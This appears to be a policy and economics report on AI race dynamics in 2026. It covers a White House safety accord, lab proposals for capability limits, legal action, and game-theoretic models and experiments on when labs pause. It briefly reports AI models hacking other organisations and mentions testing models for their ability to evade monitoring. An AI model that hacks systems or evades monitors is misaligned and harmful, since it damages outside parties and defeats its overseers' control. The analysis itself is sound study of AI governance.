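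Executives could disagree even with their own senior staff. On the day Meta's chief scientist signed the petition, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival laboratories' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom". Meta may have had no company position on slowing down, in which case the signature expressed a personal opinion.

### Asking for rules and lobbying against them

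Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, accused technology companies of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI, which had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist had called for mandatory standards that outside auditors could enforce.

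A company can consistently support one national rule and oppose a different one in every state, but while no national rule exists, a company that defeats a state audit requirement faces no compulsory audit. The charge suggests that a developer's essays are a poor guide to which laws it will accept, though it doesn't prove that Pachocki was insincere, since he doesn't run OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI was also slow to take steps that it could have taken without a law. Ball told Axios in September that the company still had no formal policy for reporting serious incidents to the public, though it was working on one.

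Anthropic was friendlier to state laws. In his second essay on pacing, Amodei listed five elements he thought any effective law should include, and he opposed a broad federal override of state rules, according to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name comes from an order Trump signed the same day, in which he told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

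*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of checks. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure they do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways. An internal team should confirm that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems. An outside auditor or evaluator should assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board should receive reports from all three and make sure the company fixes the problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards.

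The document's wording about hacking is the clearest sign that the summer's incidents influenced it. However, the signatories did not agree to limit how fast they train or release models, or to stop while they fix a fault. The checks might still slow a company down, because audits take time and a determined board committee could choose to hold back a release.

The signatories also agreed to no penalty for breaking the accord. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The companies have no common auditor or testing method, so each can choose an evaluator whose standards suit it. The weakness of internal oversight was evident the same day, when The New York Times reported that OpenAI's executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking other organisations. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns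 day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and *police yourselves*." Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks welcomed it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

The accord is much weaker than the mutual inspection that American utilities set up after Three Mile Island. The AI companies agreed to meet but not to inspect one another, and unlike the utilities, they compete for customers.

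### Choosing something to limit

Developers could discuss a joint limit at their regular meetings, and OpenAI proposed one on 22 November. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers commit not to cross common thresholds until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. He did not say where the first threshold should be or when it should apply. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reported that Altman endorsed the idea and presented it as a way to carry out the accord.

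Pachocki wanted to base the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. If a model typically gives the correct piece a one-in-ten chance, its perplexity is ten. Better models have lower perplexity. Developers usually work with the logarithm of perplexity, which they call the pretraining loss because they measure it during pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns from large amounts of text.

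OpenAI published its figures even though they showed competitors where it stood. In Armstrong's race model, public knowledge of capabilities usually makes a close contest more dangerous, but developers could hardly agree on a limit without it. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomed the disclosure but noted that the measure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining, and that companies divide up text differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. By this measure, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 were almost equal, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart.

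Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives his comparison of OpenAI's models. The last column is Anthropic's version of an index of overall capability.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
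|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was much more capable. o3's advantage came mostly from reinforcement learning, which can make a model far better without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining alone might push developers to rely more on reinforcement learning. Both companies had identified such training as a source of the summer's incidents, so a badly chosen limit could encourage the behaviour that had caused alarm. Limiting computing power would also have problems, since Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and some with far fewer.

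Kaplan preferred a combination of measures. Developers would test finished models, including for their ability to evade monitoring, and track how much AI was speeding up research. They would also let auditors work inside the company and wait before using a new model to build its successor. The combination would be harder to cheat than a single number, but also harder to agree on, because rivals would have to settle how much each measure counts. By early December, the two leading developers said they wanted common limits, but they had not agreed on what to limit.

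Meanwhile, development was getting faster. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by Mowshowitz, thought Anthropic had probably already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold set out in its own safety policy.

### Courts, Congress and the power to delay a model

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the break-in was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. A large award would make OpenAI pay for some of the harm its speed causes others. It might also make competitors more careful, as lawsuits against medical device makers seem to have done. But in early December the case was less than three weeks old, and OpenAI could not yet know whether or how much it would have to pay.

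In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in Congress that would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. It is the only one of these proposals that would directly force every American developer to slow down. It had not become law by December, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (November 2026) reported that Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, which should improve the chances of some AI law, but Trump opposes broad restrictions and could veto a bill.

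| Demand | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government support for tools to pace AI worldwide (petition, July) | Absent from the accord; companies publish some measurements voluntarily |
| Voluntary slowdowns (Pachocki, September) | OpenAI and Anthropic have each paused, on their own terms |
| Outside audits and board oversight | Voluntary under the accord, without penalties |
| Compulsory national safety standards (Pachocki, Amodei) | Not enacted |
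| Common limits on capability (Pachocki, November) | Proposed without a figure or date; Anthropic disputes the measure |
| Legal pause and ban on superintelligence (Sanders and Casar) | Introduced but not passed |
| Limit on new data centres agreed with China | No sign of an agreement |
| No ban on American open-weight models (Nvidia and others) | No ban |

None of the demands for restraint had become binding. The companies defending open models had the most success, but they only needed the government not to change anything.

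The government had already shown that it could delay a frontier model. In June, before the break-in, it used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for several weeks. Nolan reported that OpenAI then had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6 because officials found similar capabilities in it. Those orders held back individual products but did not limit training, and officials issued them because of the models' capabilities rather than any misbehaviour. After July, the administration also had evidence of misbehaviour, and it chose a voluntary accord.

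## What a warning changes in models and experiments of AI races

While AI developers were discussing a common limit in 2026, several economists published models of when such restraint can last. Unlike most earlier race models, some of these let a player see a rival stop before deciding whether to follow, and most include a disaster that ruins every competitor. The economists disagree about whether frightening news slows a race, mainly because they assume different things about what happens to a firm that waits.

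### Why a worse disaster may deter nobody

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gives the most pessimistic answer. Two players can each deploy an extremely powerful AI, and the first to do so pays a cost, *I*. With probability *π* the AI is safe. The first player then takes most of a prize, *V*, and leaves the other a share, *S*, which Tan expects to be close to zero. If the AI is unsafe, both players lose *D*, whoever built it. Their expected payoffs are:

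*first player: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I*

*second player: SπV − (1 − π)D*

The expected loss from a disaster, *(1 − π)D*, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares going first with coming second. Going first is better whenever

*V > I / ((1 − 2S)π)*.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cost is 10, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. Each player will then rush to deploy for any prize above 12.5. Deployment is worth the risk only for a prize above 37.5 if each player would lose 100 in a disaster, or above 262.5 if each would lose 1,000, but players rush at 12.5 in both cases. Tan calls the range between 12.5 and the higher threshold the "suicide region", because players in it deploy even though they expect a loss, and concludes that warning shots will not deter them.

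That conclusion is too strong even under Tan's formula. The size of the disaster cancels out, but its probability still matters because a player whose AI is unsafe wins no prize. If an incident cut the chance of safety from 80% to 50%, the trigger would rise from 12.5 to 20. This would restrain players competing for a modest prize, but would hardly restrain those who think the winner gets everything.

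The cancellation also depends on the belief that somebody will deploy anyway. Tan compares going first with coming second and leaves out the possibility that both players wait. If a player thought its rival would hold back too, the disaster would count in full against deploying.

A rival's accident could even make a firm hurry. If a firm thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 75%, letting the rival go first adds to the risk of disaster. With the loss from a disaster set at 100, the firm's trigger falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If an incident lowers its estimate for the rival to 70%, the trigger falls to zero. Tan calls this the "saviour premium". It matches the argument that a careful developer has to stay ahead of careless ones, and it makes an incident blamed on one firm's carelessness especially likely to speed up the others.

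In this model, a lab that pauses alone gives up the prize and is still exposed to its rival's mistakes. Tan proposes either sharing the prize or making the deployer alone pay for unsafe deployment. In the example, a penalty of 100 that fell only on the first player would raise the trigger to 37.5. To protect both players fully, the penalty would have to be twice the loss each would suffer. Tan acknowledges that nobody could post that much money against a global catastrophe, but a smaller penalty would still help.

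### When a rival can see the pause

Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful in *Racing to Ruin* because in their model, when one firm stops, its rival may stop too. Two firms advance at the same speed, and each chooses when to stop for good. A firm earns more the further it gets and less the further its rival gets. A disaster would end both firms' profits, but it can happen only while at least one firm is still advancing.

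A firm whose rival has stopped should also stop once the danger outweighs the gain from going on. For example, it should not continue for another month if that would raise all its future profits by 2% but carry a 3% risk of losing them. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes past this point, because the first to stop knows that its rival faces the same calculation and will follow. If firms learn that the danger is higher than they thought, they stop earlier.

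This logic is weaker when a firm is slow to notice that its rival has stopped, because the rival loses ground and is still in danger until the firm notices. If the delay is long enough, it can be rational for both firms to race forever, which makes an eventual disaster certain.

A firm may also fear that its rival would never stop, whatever it saw. In a numerical example from Fudenberg and Koh, stopping together is worth 10 times a firm's current profit per period, racing forever is worth about 1.2 times, and stopping alone while the rival never stops is worth 0.7 times. If a rival willing to stop would take two periods on average to notice, the formulas imply that a firm should stop first when it is at least 17% sure that its rival is willing.

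The firm needs so little trust because the danger in the example is extreme, with a disaster arriving after one period of racing on average. If the hazard were 40% lower, the firm would need to be 38% sure. So if an incident raised both firms' estimates from the lower hazard to the higher one, a firm would need much less trust for pausing alone to be worth trying.

Faster monitoring doesn't always help. It shortens the time a firm is exposed after stopping first, but it also reduces what a firm loses by continuing until it has proof that the other has stopped. Two firms that would have stopped together may then each wait for the other to stop first.

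Pausing alone is worthwhile in this model only because a rival may follow, so a secret pause has the drawbacks without the main benefit. OpenAI and Anthropic both gave up some of that benefit in 2026 by disclosing their summer pauses late. However, both companies planned to resume, whereas a firm that stops in this model can never restart, so it loses much more than it would from a real pause of a few weeks.

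### Progress that rivals cannot see

In a later model, from Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), firms can slow down, stop and restart. Safety research advances at a steady speed, *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. There is danger only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research, and the danger can grow with the gap. Stopping does not remove it immediately, because existing AI models remain risky until safety research catches up.

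Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them, and *h* the effective hazard, a single figure for how dangerous an all-out race would be. Fudenberg and Koh compare two outcomes, racing and keeping pace with safety. Of these, only racing is stable when *h* is below *(1 − g)(α − β)*, and only keeping pace with safety is stable when *h* is above *(1 − g)α*. Between these limits, either can be stable.

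With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = ½, the limits are 0.5 and 1. A warning that raised the effective hazard from 0.4 to 0.9 would make mutual restraint possible but not certain, as in an assurance game. If a warning raised the hazard above 1, even a firm whose rival always raced would gain by slowing down for a while.

Fudenberg and Koh set the hazard at 0.9 and consider a firm slightly ahead of its rival that slows to the speed of safety research until the rival draws level. If the rival keeps racing and the firm has to race again, the firm's total payoff is 1.5% lower than if it had raced throughout. If the rival slows down too, the payoff is about 7% higher. On these figures, the leader should slow down only if it sees at least a one-in-six chance that its rival will do the same.

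An early prototype failure could do more to slow a race than a worse failure that comes after developers have built very dangerous systems. Once capabilities are far ahead of safety research, a leader may race forever even if its rival is willing to cooperate, because waiting would mean a long period of lost growth, with the danger still there for much of it.

Developers also know more about their own unreleased models than their rivals do. If rivals learn of internal progress only after a delay, a firm can speed up secretly and build a lead before they respond. When safety advances at half the top speed of development, a six-month delay allows a secret lead equal to three months of full-speed work. At intermediate levels of danger, firms can limit development to the pace of safety only if the delay is short enough. They can do so with any delay if the danger is high enough, but even a short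 delay is too long if the danger is low enough.

Fudenberg and Koh, like Amodei and Kaplan, suggest letting outside evaluators track internal research. If a lab paused, opening its internal work to evaluators would show its rivals that it had slowed down. This would not reveal whether those rivals had secretly sped up unless they also let evaluators in.

### Whether rivals believe the warning

In these models, all the firms agree about how dangerous the technology is. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, instead gives each of two labs a private early-warning system, so they can disagree about the danger. Each lab must decide whether to pay for a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other lab.

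A lab that acts on a warning when its rivals do not may lose its place in the race. Each lab therefore acts only when the risk is very high, and does not act on weaker evidence that would persuade it in other circumstances. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis usually means that something stays in its earlier state after the conditions that produced that state have changed.

The lab could avoid this problem by persuading its rival to act too, so it might disclose the evidence. But the rival knows that the lab would gain if others slowed down, and may suspect it of exaggerating. Disclosing only the most alarming evidence adds to the suspicion, because the rival cannot tell what the lab left out.

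A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to check it. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 20% chance of severe danger, and that a lab with nothing severe to report would claim danger anyway. The claim tells the rival nothing, so its estimate stays at 20%. If the prospect of a check would deter three-quarters of false claims, the same claim raises the estimate to 50%. (These numbers are invented, and the paper's own model is more elaborate.)

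By this reasoning, rivals had good grounds to believe the warnings of summer 2026, because they could compare them with their own incidents. Yet not all of them disclosed a pause. A rival may need to believe in the danger before it slows down, but it can still fear falling behind.

A pause can also make a warning more credible, because a lab that only wanted to slow its competitors would be less willing to set itself back. A short pause just after a major release sets the lab back very little, so it is weak evidence of what the lab believes.

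### How many firms are racing

An incident may drive a firm out of the race or attract new ones. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the number of firms affects safety. The firms compete to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of building AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but slows the firm down.

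When the same total resources are spread across more firms, more of the total goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains that a disaster would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (UChicago Harris, 2026). Tan's players reason similarly.

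As in Armstrong's model, an incident that removes a competitor should make the race safer, and one that attracts new firms should make it more dangerous. Restricting computing power after an incident has a less certain effect on safety. Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but they can also lower the risk in a market with few firms, because firms spend some of the resources on safety.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are fairly optimistic about a firm that slows down alone. If it can convincingly commit to more safety and less speed, its competitors should slow down too. Because Anthropic withdrew its 2023 promise to pause, a rival would have less reason to respond to another such commitment.

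### How much one lab's restraint achieves

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) estimates how much faster labs go in a race than under a joint slowdown, which Gan calls a "common rule". In the model, three labs go through a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to use to make its models more capable. Another 5% goes to safety, and the rest goes to serving customers.

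The labs hurry partly because they are competing for a commercial prize, and arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning it. Gan calls this competition the contest. In the baseline, a lab that is a year ahead of both rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with 33% if all three are level. The labs also hurry because of the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would ruin all three, but each lab considers only its own loss, a third of the labs' combined total. Gan leaves the public's losses out of the calculation.

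Doing less research delays a lab surprisingly little. If *x* is the share of computing power spent on capability research, Gan's baseline gives a takeoff period, in months, of

*T = 12 × log₂[1 + √(0.5/x) × (2√2 − 1)]*.

When *x* is 50%, the first square root is 1 and the period is 18 months. Halving *x* to 25% raises that root to 1.41, so the expression in square brackets becomes 1 + 1.41 × 1.83, or 3.59. Its base-2 logarithm is 1.84, and multiplying that by 12 gives 22.1 months. Halving the research share therefore delays arrival by about four months. The delay is this short because Gan assumes that a lab's computing power doubles every six months whatever the lab does, and that quadrupling the computing power used for research only doubles the speed of progress.

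Gan measures total danger by the cumulative hazard, *H*, so the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e⁻ᴴ. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if it would lower *H* by at least 0.083. The lab's impatience for its profits accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, the hazard externality for 0.005 and the contest for 0.075. Under a common rule, the industry accepts any month of delay that lowers *H* by at least 0.0025, a threshold one thirty-third as large.

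| Case | Share spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize not dependent on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

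One lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one lab cut its research to the 0.06% that the common rule sets, its two rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%. By the formula above, they would finish in about 20 months, delaying the most advanced AI by about two months. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction a common rule would achieve. Most of that fall comes from the restrained lab no longer adding much danger itself, since the probability would fall to about 61% even if the rivals did not slow at all.

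Gan is therefore less optimistic than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that rivals will follow when one lab slows down. In Gan's model, when one lab slows down slightly, rivals also slow down if the prize is large enough relative to what they would keep without winning it, and speed up if it is smaller. Gan's baseline is exactly on the boundary, where rivals don't react. A voluntary promise to adopt the common rule's pace wouldn't last, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

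A brief pause sets a lab back much less than a permanent slowdown. Gan's equations imply that a lab that stopped capability research for six weeks at the start of the takeoff period would finish only about two weeks late, because it would return with more computing power. Its chance of winning against two rivals that never stopped would fall from 33.3% to 32.5%. The same pause a month before the end would delay the lab by almost the full six weeks and lower its chance to about 31%. The loss would be larger if small leads mattered more. In the baseline, though, a lab would lose little by pausing briefly after an incident, and the more serious problem is that such a pause slows the race only a little.

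### How far to trust the numbers

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% probability from an illustrative scenario by the AI Futures Project and assumed the 50% research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would choose that share. The result, a comparison with the common rule, depends on these inputs.

If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it to 3.8%, a reduction of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 in the baseline. If the takeoff period lasts 36 months at full speed, a common rule extends it to 84 months. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed 50% share. With the baseline contest and a nine-month period, Gan finds that labs spend 95% of their computing power on research and finish in seven months.

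The case for delay also depends on safety research producing useful results in the extra time. If it produced a quarter less each month, racing labs would move to 95% research and the probability of catastrophe would reach 89%. If it produced nothing, even a common rule would not slow the labs down, because delay would only expose them to dangerous models for longer.

Gan attributes most of the harm from racing to the contest, but this result depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and a common rule. If the hazard externality is removed first, the contest accounts for only 39% of the gap. The two orders average 65%, or 44% with a full-speed probability of 25%.

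Gan does not model an incident, but the results suggest that news of AI's danger would slow the labs down and news of its power would speed them up. If the labs doubled their estimate of the danger, the benefit of a month's delay would also double. News of power would raise the prize, which makes up half of what the labs have at stake in the baseline. If it made up three-quarters, they would put 95% of their computing power into research, and the probability of catastrophe would rise to 81%. If it made up a quarter, they would cut research to 8%, and the probability would be 49%.

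### The White House accord in Gan's model

Gan concludes that the White House accord will not slow the race, because it leaves each lab free to choose how much of its computing power goes to research. The accord's audits could still make labs use more of their computing power for safety. If that share rose from 5% to 25%, labs would put all of the remaining 75% into capability research, and the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. If labs also followed a common rule on research, the probability would be about 4%.

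The accord has no effect on speed in Gan's model, which follows almost directly from leaving out any delays that auditors and board committees might cause. The more informative result is that labs respond to safety improvements by racing harder. When Gan makes safety research more productive, faster development cancels about a quarter to a third of the safety gain.

In this model, only a common rule or complete openness slows the labs. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and each would bear the full danger of advancing the shared frontier. They would then choose the same pace as under a common rule. Real open releases come late, leave some research private, and help foreign competitors, whom Gan leaves out. The result therefore only weakly supports the case made by the companies that defended open models after the Hugging Face break-in.

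### People in an experimental race

Fernández Domingos and Han tested how people behave in a simple race between two players. In every round, each player chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved the player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved the player one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a one-in-five chance of being the last.

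Each unsafe choice also raised the player's own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who was unsafe in half the rounds faced half of that maximum. The setback could happen only at the end, and only to a player who had won or tied.

Before the experiment, the researchers registered a prediction that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful, but they found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. They had also expected people's general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate task, to predict unsafe choices, but it did not. They then looked for other patterns. Those findings are exploratory and need to be confirmed in a new experiment.

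The clearest pattern was that participants were more likely to choose unsafe after their opponent had done so. The analysis covered 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onwards. The estimated coefficient for an opponent's previous unsafe choice was between 0.607 and 0.640, which means the odds of choosing unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high (*e* raised to the power of the coefficient). This would raise a 50% chance of choosing unsafe to about 65%.

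*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* provides weaker evidence about falling behind than its title suggests. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was ahead lowered that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just been unsafe against a safe opponent, a larger lead instead slightly raised the estimated odds of another unsafe choice.

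The experiment does not test how people respond to an incident during a race. Players knew the maximum risk from the start, and nobody suffered or saw a setback until the race was over. The similar behaviour at 60% and 90% therefore does not show that companies would ignore an accident. A better test would impose some setbacks midway, tell both players, and measure whether the unaffected player slowed down.

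If one lab pauses while its rival continues, the patterns are mildly encouraging about how the rival would behave. The rival would have seen a cautious choice and moved further ahead, and both were associated with safer play, at least among players who had themselves played safe. The lab that paused would be in the opposite position, behind a rival that had not stopped, and would be more tempted to cut corners if these exploratory findings hold for companies. However, the participants could not pause, because even a safe choice moved them forward.
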